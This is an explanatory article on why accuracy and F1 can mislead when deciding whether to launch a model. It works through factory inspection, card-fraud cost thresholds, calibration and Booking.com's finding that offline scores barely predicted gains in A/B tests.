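# Linking AI accuracy metrics to business outcomes, and why a fixed accuracy target can mislead

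## Accuracy, F1 and business value

The people who build artificial intelligence systems and the people who pay for them usually measure success differently. Builders use technical metrics, which compare a model's outputs with known correct answers. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of all cases the model gets right. The organisation that deploys the system cares about business metrics, which measure what it wants from the system, such as profit, hours saved, bookings, retained customers or patients treated. The two kinds of metric are only loosely related, so a better technical score does not guarantee a better business result. Many organisations nevertheless decide whether to launch a system by a fixed accuracy target, a single technical score that it must reach before deployment.

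Judging a fixed accuracy target requires a few terms. Most of them come from the simple situation in which a model answers yes or no about each case and the correct answer is also yes or no.

### Four outcomes and four scores

Suppose a factory uses a camera and a model to flag faulty parts. Statisticians call what the model is looking for "positive", so here a faulty part is a positive case. There are four possible outcomes. A true positive is a faulty part that the model flags, and a true negative is a sound part that it doesn't flag. A false positive (a false alarm) is a sound part that it flags, and a false negative (a miss) is a faulty part that it doesn't flag.

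The usual scores are fractions built from these four counts:

- Accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / all cases.
- Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives). This is the share of the model's flags that are right.
- Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives). This is the share of the faulty parts that the model flags. Doctors call it sensitivity.
- F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives). This is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. A model with perfect precision and 2% recall has an F1 of 0.04, where the ordinary average would be 0.51.

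Here are two models that each inspect the same 1,000 parts, 50 of them faulty.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 20 | 45 |
| False negatives (misses) | 30 | 5 |
| False positives (false alarms) | 10 | 35 |
| True negatives | 940 | 915 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 96% |
| Precision | 67% | 56% |
| Recall | 40% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Both models classify 960 of 1,000 parts correctly, but Model A ships 25 more faulty parts than Model B, which scraps 25 more sound ones. Which model the factory should buy depends on which of these errors costs it more, and accuracy doesn't measure that. Model B has the higher F1, but Model A is the better purchase if scrapping a sound part costs more than shipping a faulty one. Passing every part without inspection would score 95% accuracy, one point below both models.

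In *Machine Learning Experiences*, Cohoon and Furman (2025) describe how their team of software testers at IBM trained a model to predict which code fixes would introduce a new error. The first version scored above 95% and the team was "ecstatic". Then they worked out that bad fixes were so rare that a model could score that well by answering "good fix" every time, and that theirs was doing so. The team also disagreed about one set of results. One member was pleased because 7 of the model's 8 warnings were right (a precision of 88%). Another was disappointed because the model had caught only 7 of the 30 bad fixes (a recall of 23%). Both had read the results correctly, but the first was thinking about the reviewing time that false alarms would waste, and the second about the errors that would slip through.

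### The base rate and the decision threshold

The base rate is the share of cases that are positive, which is 5% in the factory. Accuracy, precision and F1 all depend on it, so they can change even if the model stays the same.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in their tutorial *Performance metrics in machine learning*, use constructed numbers to show how the share of positive cases affects precision and F1. Their model catches 80% of positive cases and correctly rejects 90% of negative ones (its specificity), and only the mix of 10,000 cases changes. When half the cases are positive, the model catches 4,000 of 5,000 and raises 500 false alarms, so its precision is 0.889 and its F1 is 0.842. When one case in a thousand is positive, it catches 8 of 10 but raises 999 false alarms among the 9,990 negatives, so its precision falls to 0.008 and its F1 to 0.016.

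Accuracy goes up over the same range, from 0.850 to 0.900. The reason is plain once accuracy is in this form:

accuracy = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × specificity

As positive cases become rarer, recall contributes less to accuracy, which approaches specificity, the higher of the two rates in this model. So a buyer whose data hold one positive case in a thousand learns very little from a supplier's precision on a test set that is half positive. Moving to new data tends to change recall and specificity too, but the buyer can calculate beforehand only the effect of the different share of positive cases.

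F1 does not count true negatives, and it depends on which class is called positive. In a tutorial example from Baygin and colleagues, a model has 90 hits, 10 misses and 10 false alarms. As the number of true negatives rises from 0 to 10,000, accuracy climbs from 0.818 to 0.998 while F1 stays at 0.900. F1 therefore suits tasks where negative cases are plentiful and unimportant, such as web pages irrelevant to a search, but not tasks where correctly dismissing a case saves the organisation work. In another of the tutorial's examples, one set of 1,000 predictions has an accuracy of 0.970, but its F1 is 0.727 with one class as the positive and 0.984 with the other. A contract target of "an F1 of 0.9" is ambiguous unless the positive class is named.

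All four scores also depend on the decision threshold, which the organisation can change without retraining the model. Most models of this kind produce a number, say between 0 and 1, and somebody chooses the level above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more of the true cases but raises more false alarms. Baygin and colleagues apply five rules for choosing the threshold to a single set of model outputs, and recall ranges from 0.780 to 0.950. When they assume that a miss costs twenty times as much as a false alarm, the threshold with the highest F1 (0.738) is the most expensive of the five, and the one with the lowest F1 (0.515) is the cheapest.

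### Quality and value

Weather forecasters argued about accuracy long before machine learning existed. In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of experimental tornado forecasts for districts in the central and eastern United States. His forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. According to *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), G. K. Gilbert pointed out within two months that a forecaster who predicted "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time.

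Finley's forecasts were nevertheless much more useful than Gilbert's rule. Tornadoes occurred on only 51 occasions, a base rate below 2%, and 28 of his 100 tornado warnings came true, so he caught more than half of them. That November, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different way of scoring the forecasts and a simple formula for the average profit per prediction. Murphy thinks this was quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of the monetary value of a weather forecast.

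The clearest early statement of the general point is Murphy's 1993 essay, which separates three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is how well the forecast matches what the forecaster privately believes. Quality is how well it matches what then happens. Value is the benefit people get from using it to make decisions. In these terms, a technical metric measures quality and a business metric measures value.

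A forecast's quality and its value can differ, and a guide to checking forecasts from the Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research (CAWCR) gives two examples. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value, because everybody expects clear skies anyway. In the second example, a computer model correctly predicts scattered thunderstorms over a region but puts them in the wrong spots. Most standard scores would rate that forecast as poor, yet a forecaster writing the public bulletin could find it very useful.

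On this view, a model's value depends on whether it changes what someone does. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's remark that forecasts have "no intrinsic value" and gain it only by influencing their users' decisions. Value can also be negative. Brooks and Doswell (1996), summarising Murphy's scheme, define it as the benefits "(or losses)" to users. A factory manager who ignores the flags gets no value from either model in the table above, and one who scraps every flagged part might lose money on both.

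Murphy's essay also argues that the relationship between quality and value is not a straight line, and that when people reduce quality to a single measure, value can fall even as that measure improves. Accuracy is only one of the nine aspects of quality Murphy counted. Other fields have been slow to take this up. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022), a survey of how researchers predict power prices, still describes the move from statistical to economic evaluation as under way, nearly thirty years after the essay appeared.

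### Offline tests and A/B tests

Measuring a model's quality and measuring its value require different kinds of test. An offline test scores a model on stored data, without real users, and produces a set of technical metrics. Cohoon and Furman follow the usual method of holding back about 20% of the records, training the model on the rest, and comparing its predictions for the held-back records with the recorded answers. They also suggest running the model on newer records to see how many problems it would have caught if it had been in use. Offline tests are inexpensive and repeatable, and a team can run hundreds of them before showing the model to anyone.

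An offline test uses stored data, so it cannot measure how people respond to the system, such as whether an inspector will trust the flags or whether a shopper who sees a different list of products will buy more. An A/B test measures these responses in a live experiment. It randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares a business metric between the two groups. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large for chance to explain comes from the new version. A/B tests take time and require many users, some of whom may spend weeks with something worse than what they had.

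### What practitioners measure

Data scientists know that business results matter more than technical metrics. In a 2023 survey of 328 analytics professionals in 49 countries, summarised in Rexer Analytics' *Download Our Reports*, respondents identified return on investment as the most important measure of success, but only 41% reported measuring it. Eric Siegel's article on the results, *Survey*, adds that they ranked business measures in general highest but most often measured technical ones, such as lift, which is how many times better than guessing a model does, and AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Only 48% said their organisation measures the performance of its analytics projects always or most of the time, and 32% said their models usually reach deployment.

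Siegel, a machine-learning consultant, connects these findings. The standard software reports only technical metrics, so data scientists present those to managers. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Leaders Should Know About Measuring AI Project Value*, Siegel argues that a manager who hears only how a model compares with guessing cannot tell what it is worth, and must either approve it on faith or drop it. Most, in Siegel's account, drop it. This is plausible, but the survey figures show only that both problems exist, not that one causes the other. Siegel also helped write the survey's deployment questions and sells a book on the remedy.

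Rexer Analytics lists no edition of its survey after 2023. The closest thing to an update is Gartner's (2025) survey of 504 data and analytics executives, carried out in late 2024. Thirty percent of them named the inability to measure the effect of data, analytics and AI on business outcomes as their top challenge, and most had no defined business metrics for their projects. Gartner's findings are consistent with Rexer's, but the two surveys do not establish a trend because Rexer asked practitioners and Gartner asked executives.

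### Why organisations set a fixed accuracy target

An organisation that cannot measure value still has to decide when a system is good enough, and a fixed accuracy target gives it a rule. CAWCR's guide calls accuracy "simple, intuitive", but warns that it can be very misleading for rare events. Any board member can understand a target such as "it must get 95% of orders right", the figure McDonald's had in mind for automated drive-through ordering.

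A fixed accuracy target is also easy to write into a contract. Buyer and supplier can agree on a test set and a score, and an outsider can check the result. A profit target would be much harder to write fairly, because profit depends on the buyer's prices, staff and customers, which the supplier doesn't control. An accuracy target also resembles a pass mark, familiar to most people from school, so a manager who launches at 95% and holds back at 94% can defend both decisions.

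An accuracy target is only partly like a pass mark, because examiners control how hard the exam is, whereas the same 95% target can be trivial for one set of cases and impossible for another. If 1% of cases are positive, a system that always answers "no" is 99% accurate. On a hard task, the staff now doing the job may never have come near 95%. Their score on the same measure is the human baseline, and a target chosen without knowing it could block a system that would improve on current practice. Because some weather is easier to predict, forecasters report skill, which is accuracy relative to a reference forecast.

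The relevant figure for a launch decision is the break-even accuracy, the score at which using the system is worth as much as not using it. It depends on each business's costs and base rate, so it is unlikely to be a round number like 95%.

There is also a smaller, purely statistical problem, which is that a test score is an estimate from a limited number of cases. If a system gets 95 of 100 test cases right, the standard formula that Baygin and colleagues give for such proportions puts its true accuracy between about 89% and 98%, with 95% confidence. A supplier can therefore pass or fail a test of that size by luck.

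## Why a less accurate card-fraud model can save more money

As the factory example showed, accuracy doesn't reflect what each kind of error costs. A bank can calculate how much this matters for card fraud, because it can roughly estimate the cost of a missed fraud and of a blocked genuine payment.

### Siegel's bank

Siegel's article in MIT Sloan Management Review describes an imaginary bank whose customers make 100 million card payments a year. One payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, or 100,000 a year. Each fraud the bank fails to block costs it $500 on average. Each genuine payment it blocks costs $100, because the customer may switch to another card for that purchase and later ones.

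In Siegel's spreadsheet *How much does card fraud detection save a bank?*, a bank that approves every payment is right 99.9% of the time and loses $50 million a year. If it instead uses a model to score each payment for risk and blocks the riskiest 200,000, it stops 60,000 fraudulent payments and 140,000 genuine ones. Another 40,000 frauds get through. The false alarms cost $14 million and the missed frauds $20 million, for a total of $34 million. The bank saves $16 million, although its accuracy drops to 99.8%.

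A launch rule requiring 99.9% accuracy would reject this model, even though doing nothing would meet it. Lowering the target wouldn't solve the problem, because the break-even accuracy depends on how many frauds a model catches. Blocking saves the bank money as long as it stops fewer than five genuine payments for every fraud it stops. A model that caught every fraud would break even at 500,000 false alarms, or 99.5% accuracy, while one that caught only a tenth of the frauds would break even at 99.86%.

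F1 can also mislead. The table below adds a cautious setting in which the bank blocks only 31,000 payments. The counts for this setting are invented for the comparison.

| | Approve everything | Siegel's setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 0 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Frauds missed | 100,000 | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| False alarms | 0 | 140,000 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 99.90% | 99.82% | 99.93% |
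| Precision | undefined | 30% | 97% |
| Recall | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Cost of errors | $50.0 million | $34.0 million | $35.1 million |
| Saving | $0 | $16.0 million | $14.9 million |

The cautious setting has better accuracy, precision and F1 than Siegel's but saves $1.1 million less. It also shows that Siegel goes too far in writing that a fraud model can, in general, save money only by sacrificing a little accuracy. Blocking a group of payments raises accuracy whenever more than half of them are fraudulent.

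### The cost-based threshold

Suppose the two settings are decision thresholds on the same model. Moving from the cautious threshold to Siegel's blocks another 169,000 payments, of which 30,000 (17.8%) are fraudulent. Accuracy falls because most of these payments are genuine, but the saving rises because stopping the fraud is worth $15 million, more than the $13.9 million cost of annoying 139,000 customers.

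The general rule comes from Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*: for each case, choose the action with the lowest expected cost. The expected cost of an action is the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. If a payment has a probability p of being fraudulent, approving it costs 500 × p dollars on average and blocking it costs 100 × (1 − p). Blocking is cheaper when

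p > 100 / (100 + 500) = 1/6, or about 17%.

With other error costs, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two error costs. This assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. If they have a cost or a benefit, each error cost is the cost of the wrong decision minus the cost of the right one, with benefits counted as negative costs. Only the ratio of the two error costs matters, so errors costing $1 and $5 give the same threshold as errors costing $100 and $500.

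If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 1/2, which also maximises accuracy. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms use this threshold implicitly. To save money, the bank should also block payments with a fraud probability between 1/6 and 1/2, even though most are genuine and blocking them lowers its accuracy. Elkan likewise notes that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment even when it is probably legitimate.

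The rule also suggests that this model could save more than $16 million. Of the extra 169,000 payments, 17.8% are fraudulent, barely above 1/6. Unless they all carry nearly the same risk, some have a fraud risk below 1/6, and the bank would save more by approving those.

Elkan warns against recording a missed profit as a cost. A well-known set of German loan data comes with a cost table that assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to a correct decision. But refusing an applicant has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not they would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same entry. The 1 is a forgone profit and should appear instead as a gain from lending to good customers. This mistake doesn't change which loans the bank should refuse, because the difference between lending and refusing stays the same for each type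 of customer. However, it distorts the totals when the bank compares groups of applicants with different numbers of good customers.

### Calibration

The one-in-six rule works only if about 17% of the payments that the model scores at about 0.17 turn out to be fraudulent. A model whose scores match actual fraud rates in this way is called calibrated.

Accuracy does not show whether a model's probabilities are well calibrated. Baygin and colleagues made three versions of the same predictions for 5,000 constructed cases: one calibrated, one overconfident (every probability is pushed towards 0 or 1) and one underconfident (every probability is pulled towards 0.5). All three have an accuracy of 76.9% and an AUC of 0.825, because the changes keep the cases in the same order and each case on the same side of 0.5. However, the average gap between predicted and observed rates is about 1 percentage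 point for the calibrated version and 9 to 11 points for the others.

At a threshold of 1/6, the three versions lead to different decisions. Under the formula that generated them, a bank using the overconfident version would block a payment only when the true fraud probability exceeded 31%, while a bank using the underconfident version would start blocking at 4%. Blocking a payment at 4% saves an expected $20 in fraud but costs an expected $96 in customer annoyance.

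*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a medical version of the problem. Dividing all of a cancer model's predictions by ten would not change its AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order. But a patient with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4%, and would probably decline a biopsy.

One common remedy is to recalibrate, which means using cases with known outcomes to convert the model's scores into realistic probabilities. Another is to skip the formula, try many thresholds on past data and keep the one with the lowest cost. Elkan recommends something similar for naive Bayes, a simple model that tends to rank cases correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme.

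A threshold found by trial and error might not be the best one for new data. Baygin and colleagues chose the cheapest threshold on one set of 2,000 cases and applied it to another 2,000, where a different rule turned out to be slightly cheaper. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, says that the formula can in theory replace this search, provided that the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful.

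### Net benefit

Medical statisticians use the same idea in a different form. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, infer how a patient weighs a missed disease against unnecessary treatment from the lowest probability of disease at which the patient would choose treatment. For example, a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds at that threshold are 1 to 9, so the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

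The net benefit of a model at a threshold t is

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t),

where n is the number of cases. The last factor works like an exchange rate, as Vickers and colleagues put it, because it converts false positives into the units of true positives. At the bank's threshold of 1/6 the rate is 1/5, so five false alarms cancel out one caught fraud. Siegel's setting catches 60,000 frauds and loses the equivalent of 28,000 to false alarms. It is worth as much as stopping 32,000 frauds with no false alarms, and at $500 each that is the same $16 million. The cautious setting comes out at 29,800 frauds, or $14.9 million.

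A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds and compares the model with treating everyone and treating no one. In an invented prostate biopsy example from Vickers and colleagues, the model is the best choice at most thresholds. Below about 2 or 3%, biopsying every patient does slightly better, because a patient worried enough to want a biopsy at so low a risk would not want to rely on an imperfect model.

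*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) defines a weighted accuracy, which weights each case by the cost of getting it wrong. The paper proves that, if these costs are the same for every case of a given type, the model with the highest weighted accuracy also costs the least. In its example, a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm and 20% of cases are positive. A model that labels every case negative has a higher ordinary accuracy than a real model (80% versus 65%) but a lower weighted accuracy (31% versus 71%).

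For Siegel's bank, weighted accuracy is 99.50% for approving everything, 99.65% for the cautious setting and 99.66% for Siegel's setting. It ranks the three options correctly, but a manager would be unlikely to guess that the gap between 99.50% and 99.66% is worth $16 million a year.

### When nobody knows the costs

The bank can only estimate what its errors cost. The $500 is fairly easy to estimate from past losses, but the $100 is harder because it depends on what annoyed customers do over the following months. A reader commenting on Siegel's article asked how a bank could quantify such figures accurately. Replying to another comment, Siegel said that a reasonable estimate is much better than the usual practice of making none.

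A stronger reply is that a metric that leaves out costs still assumes them. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that choosing a model by accuracy is equivalent to minimising cost on the assumption that both errors cost the same. In criminal sentencing, that would mean counting a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad. The assumption is very common. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 research conferences, and accuracy was the most common metric at two of them. A bank that picks a threshold also assumes a relative cost for its errors, even if nobody there has written it down.

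A poor estimate is still unsafe to use. The table below keeps the cost of a missed fraud at $500 and varies the cost of a false alarm.

| Cost of a false alarm | Saving, Siegel's setting | Saving, cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $23.0 million | $14.95 million |
| $100 | $16.0 million | $14.9 million |
| $150 | $9.0 million | $14.85 million |
| $200 | $2.0 million | $14.8 million |
| $250 | −$5.0 million | $14.75 million |

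Siegel's setting is better than the cautious one only while a false alarm costs less than about $108, and above $214 it is worse than having no model. The bank can only guess at this cost, and a small error in its guess would reverse the choice between the two settings. The cautious setting saves nearly the same amount throughout this range, so a bank that did not know whether the true cost was $50 or $200 could reasonably prefer it. That conclusion depends on the invented counts, since a real model might not reach 97% precision while catching 30% of frauds.

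Recalculating a result under different assumptions like this is called sensitivity analysis. Siegel does it with real e-commerce payments in Machine Learning Times' *Predictive AI Must Be Valuated*. In the example, a bank handles 10 million payments a quarter, 3.5% of them fraudulent. A missed fraud costs the full amount of the payment, and a false alarm costs $75. The best of three models saves the most, just over $26 million, when the bank blocks the riskiest 2.94% of payments.

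If fraud costs the bank only 80% of the amount, because it recovers some of the money, the maximum saving falls to $20 million and the best share to block falls only slightly, from 2.94% to 2.62%. If, instead, a false alarm costs only $50, the maximum saving rises to $28.6 million and the best share to block rises to 3.47%. Recovering some of the money has a proportionally larger effect on the saving than on the best share to block, while cheaper false alarms have a proportionally larger effect on the share.

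The savings curve is fairly flat around its peak because payments close to the threshold cost about the same to block as to approve. Small mistakes in placing the threshold therefore cost little. Blocking 2.33% of payments instead of 2.94% still saves $25 million and cuts the number of wrongly blocked payments from 72,000 to 35,000. Accuracy is about 98.1% at the lower share and 98.0% at the higher one, so the more accurate setting again saves less. A bank that worries about angry customers might still choose it, because the $75 only partly accounts for their anger.

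Flores and colleagues suggest a more formal method, averaging a model's cost over the range of thresholds the organisation considers plausible. If Siegel's bank believed a false alarm cost between $50 and $200, the range would run from 9% to 29%, so a model's performance at a threshold of 50% would not affect its average.

### Costs that vary by payment

Siegel's bank uses one average cost for all frauds, but missing a $5,000 fraud costs more than missing a $5 one. Elkan's rule still works if each payment has its own costs, and the threshold then depends on the amount.

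Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial from a software company, applies this to 284,807 real card payments from two days, 492 of them fraudulent. The tutorial assumes that the card operator earns 2% on each genuine payment it approves, loses the full amount plus €20 on each fraud it approves, and loses €10 when it refuses a genuine payment. The threshold for refusing a payment therefore falls from about 33% for the smallest payments to 9% at €100 and about 2% for the largest. The tutorial trains a model on half of the payments and calculates the profit on the other half.

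| Rule | Profit |
|---|---|
| Approve everything | €216,525 |
| Refuse above a probability of 50% | €235,235 |
| Refuse above one threshold, chosen for profit (3%) | €238,123 |
| Threshold depends on amount | €237,032 |
| Threshold depends on amount, after recalibration | €238,588 |
| Perfect knowledge of which payments are frauds | €251,032 |

Most of the gain comes from using a model at all. Replacing the default 50% threshold with a cost-based rule adds between €1,800 and €3,400, and the cost-based rules differ from one another by even less. The test half contains only 246 frauds, so the order of those rules could easily change with more data, as the tutorial cautions.

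A payment's amount matters more when a bank can check only a limited number of payments. Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, tested this on 118,108 real online payments, assuming that reviewers could examine 1% of them. The 1% with the highest fraud scores contained 19% of the money in fraudulent payments. When Wu used the same model but ranked payments by fraud score multiplied by amount, the share rose to 38%.

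The ranking that found twice as much stolen money had an average precision of 0.31, down from 0.55. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall. A practical drawback of this ranking was that genuine payments made up 67% of the money it flagged, instead of 11%. Wu did not estimate the cost of false alarms, so the results do not establish which ranking would save a bank more. On a second, simulated set of payments, the ordinary ranking already found 99% of the fraudulent money, so there was almost nothing to gain.

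False alarms can also cost more on larger payments. *From Prediction to Decision* (2026) assumes this in its reward table for simulated card payments, then varies the table to check that its conclusions don't depend on one set of values.

### Inspecting circuit boards

Some organisations cannot put a monetary cost on their errors but know what they require of a system. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) studies an example from electronics manufacturing. Cameras inspect the solder joints on circuit boards and flag any that look faulty, and a person checks each flag. About 99% of the flags in its data were false calls, where nothing was wrong with the joint. A model that dismissed false calls automatically would save a lot of checking, but any real defect it dismissed would go on to the next stage of production.

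Pfab and Rothering set two requirements, which they describe as realistic for a factory. The model should let through at most 1% of real defects and remove at least 40% of false calls. They trained several types of model, and chose and tuned them first by standard metrics, then by metrics built from the two requirements. One of the new metrics equals the share of false calls removed if the model meets the 1% limit, and is negative if it doesn't. The table gives averages over ten runs for three of the models.

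| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Defects let through (limit 1%) | False calls removed (minimum 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss every flag | 99.2% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| XGBoost, tuned by standard metrics | 99.3% | 0.70 | 7.8% | 99.3% |
| Balanced random forest, tuned by the requirements | 79.9% | 0.07 | 0.8% | 79.7% |

XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, scored best on every standard metric, but it let through nearly eight times as many defects as the limit allowed. Its accuracy and F1 did not reflect this. The balanced random forest, another method based on decision trees, met both requirements with an F1 of 0.07. An ordinary random forest tuned in the same way also met them on average. Pfab and Rothering calculate that a model could reach an F1 of 0.995 and still miss the requirements.

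These requirements are also fixed targets, but they are more useful than an accuracy target because each concerns something the factory cares about. Even so, a 1% limit implicitly assumes how much a missed defect costs relative to a manual check. Among 1,000 flags, about 8 are real defects, and the balanced random forest leaves inspectors roughly 194 more false calls than XGBoost while stopping about 0.56 more defects. It is the better choice only if a missed defect costs more than about 350 manual checks. That may well be true in electronics, but the study does not include the costs needed to confirm it.

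Two models met the requirements in the test but not on later data. Pfab and Rothering had trained and tested the models on a random split of the older half of their data, and they then ran these two on five later periods. The balanced random forest let through 5% to 9% of defects, and the ordinary random forest 10% to 15%. Both exceeded the 1% limit in all five periods because the mix of flags had changed over time.

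A factory might not notice such a failure, because inspectors would no longer check the flags that the model dismissed, which is how they would find the missed defects. Pfab and Rothering suggest having a person check a random sample of the dismissed flags, which would use some of the time the model saves.

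## Better model scores without better sales at Booking.com

A bank can use stored payments to estimate what a fraud model is worth, but the value of a travel website's model depends on how visitors respond to it. Booking.com therefore runs A/B tests on its models. In *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (2019), Booking.com data scientists Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez compared the test results with the models' offline scores and found almost no relationship.

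### How Booking.com tests a model

Booking.com had about 150 customer-facing models at the time. One estimated how flexible a visitor was about travel dates. Another predicted whether a visitor was planning a family trip, so the site could remind them to add their children to the search before they chose a hotel without room for the whole family.

Each model first goes through an offline test. Models that give a yes-or-no answer get an AUC score. Models that put items in order get a mean reciprocal rank, which scores each case 1 if the right item comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averages the scores. Bernardi and colleagues call this result "just a health check". An A/B test then measures the model's value by its effect on a business metric such as conversion (the share of visitors who book), cancellations or requests to customer service.

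Comparing an old model with its replacement requires care because the two usually agree. Motohashi (2019) gives an example in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a set of Japanese lecture slides on the paper. The current model is right 80% of the time. The new one corrects half of its mistakes but makes new mistakes in 5% of cases, so its accuracy is 85%. The two models give different answers in only 15% of cases, and all other visitors see the same page whichever model is running. Booking.com therefore compares only the visitors on whom the models disagree. Including everyone would dilute the effect, and the test would need about seven times as much traffic to detect it.

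### A correlation near zero

The study covers 23 comparisons, each between a model that had already proved its value in an A/B test and a proposed replacement. For each pair, Bernardi and colleagues plotted the change in the offline score against the change in the business metric. Most of the replacements scored better offline, but the correlation between the two changes was −0.1, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. That figure comes from *Surprise*, a Data Science Central article about the paper. The article counts 46 pairs, but 46 is the number of models.

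With only 23 pairs, the standard formula gives a 90% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.3 for the correlation, which rules out a strong positive relationship but not a weak one.

The choice of models also lowers the correlation. Every comparison starts from a model that already worked, so the data include the smaller gains from later versions but not the large gain from introducing a good first model. Suppose the correlation across all models, including first versions, were 0.5. If the offline gains of later versions varied only a third as much, the same underlying relationship would produce a correlation of about 0.19 among them, which is within the interval. Random error in the A/B tests would lower it further.

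*150 Successful Machine Learning Models* also reports that Booking.com's machine-learning projects tended to bring higher returns than its other successful projects, so the finding does not mean accuracy is unimportant. It shows only that the offline scores could not predict which of the next versions would sell more rooms, or how many more.

### Why a better score may not bring more bookings

Bernardi and colleagues suggest four reasons. One is that business value levels off as a model improves. Suppose 100 families forget to enter their children and the first version of the family model catches 90 of them. A version that catches 95 scores better offline, but it can help only five more families. Airbnb, the home-rental site, had a similar experience with its search results. Haldar, Abdool and colleagues (2018) write in *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* that the first machine-learned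 ranking model produced one of the largest increases in bookings in the company's history. Later versions added to the gain until it levelled off, after which long runs of experiments had no effect.

A related problem is that each new version affects fewer visitors. In Motohashi's example, the models disagreed about 15% of visitors. If the next version differed from its predecessor on only 3%, the test would take five times as long to collect the same number of affected visitors. Even a 2% rise in bookings among them would be a rise of only about 0.06% across the site, and tests would miss many real improvements of this size. *Learning to Match* (Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi, 2018) describes the same problem for new models. If a model picks out very few visitors for special treatment, both its commercial effect and the chance of detecting that effect are small.

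Very accurate predictions may also unsettle people, which Bernardi and colleagues call the uncanny valley effect. Their explanation is plausible, but they support it with an example, a system that recommended destinations by predicting a traveller's next step from the current one, and not with a measured loss of bookings. Errors can unsettle customers too. In a study of hotel chatbots described by Texas A&M (2026), inaccurate answers caused more discomfort than either of the other two flaws tested, and discomfort nearly doubled the likelihood that people would delay or abandon a booking. That study looked at chatbots' flaws, so it doesn't show whether a system can be too accurate.

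The last and best-documented reason is that teams often train models to increase clicks as a proxy for bookings, because clicks are common and bookings are rare. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was looking at. People clicked, presumably to compare them, but fewer booked because they had so many near-identical options.

Airbnb found the same gap when it tried to make up for its shortage of booking data. Guests who book a home have often spent a long time on its page, so Haldar and colleagues trained a model to predict both long views and bookings. In a live test, long views rose by a large margin, but bookings did not change. People had many reasons to look at homes they would never book. Some homes with many long views and few bookings were beautiful but expensive, some had long descriptions that were hard to follow, and some were simply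 funny.

Spotify's *When Proxy Metrics Break* describes the same pattern in music streaming, where a team raises a proxy such as likes by 20% and the long-term metric barely moves. Likes are a useful sign when people give them spontaneously, but a change designed to produce likes can do so without helping anyone find music they enjoy.

A proxy can also be a poor choice from the start. Booking.com has no direct record of how flexible a traveller is, so it has to choose a definition. Mavridis and colleagues list several possibilities, such as the number of dates a visitor considers or the probability that they change their dates before booking. Each definition leads to a different model, and a model's high accuracy does not show that its definition is the right one. When several definitions look reasonable, Booking.com A/B tests them all. Bernardi and colleagues found that redefining the problem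 often brought larger gains than improving the model, for example when they estimated guests' preferences from their written reviews instead of their clicks.

### The cost of a slower page

Offline tests normally don't measure how long a model takes to respond. Booking.com measured the effect of this delay by deliberately slowing its site for some visitors. Increasing latency, the time a visitor waits for a response, by about 30% reduced conversion by about 0.5%. A more accurate model that slowed the site that much would have to raise conversion by about 0.5% to make up for the delay.

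To separate the harm done by this delay from the benefit of better predictions, Booking.com sometimes adds a third group to its A/B tests. In one group the site runs the model and uses its output, in another it runs the model but ignores the output, and in the third it doesn't run the model. The difference between the last two groups measures the harm. The company also keeps its models small and calculates some predictions in advance. By 2024 it was running more than 480 models with a latency below 20 milliseconds, according to InfoQ (2026).

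### The Netflix Prize

Netflix had already had to decide whether extra accuracy was worth its cost. In 2006 the company, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% better than its own system. Netflix measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, which is roughly the typical gap between predicted and actual stars, with large gaps counting for more. In 2009 the team BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won by reducing the error from 0.9525 to 0.8567 stars, or 10.06%.

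Netflix never used the full winning system. Two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. The company had also moved to streaming, where it could record what people watched and depended less on their ratings. It did adopt two methods from the entry that won an interim prize in 2007, which blended 107 models and reduced the error by 8.43%. A much simpler system could therefore provide most of the improvement.

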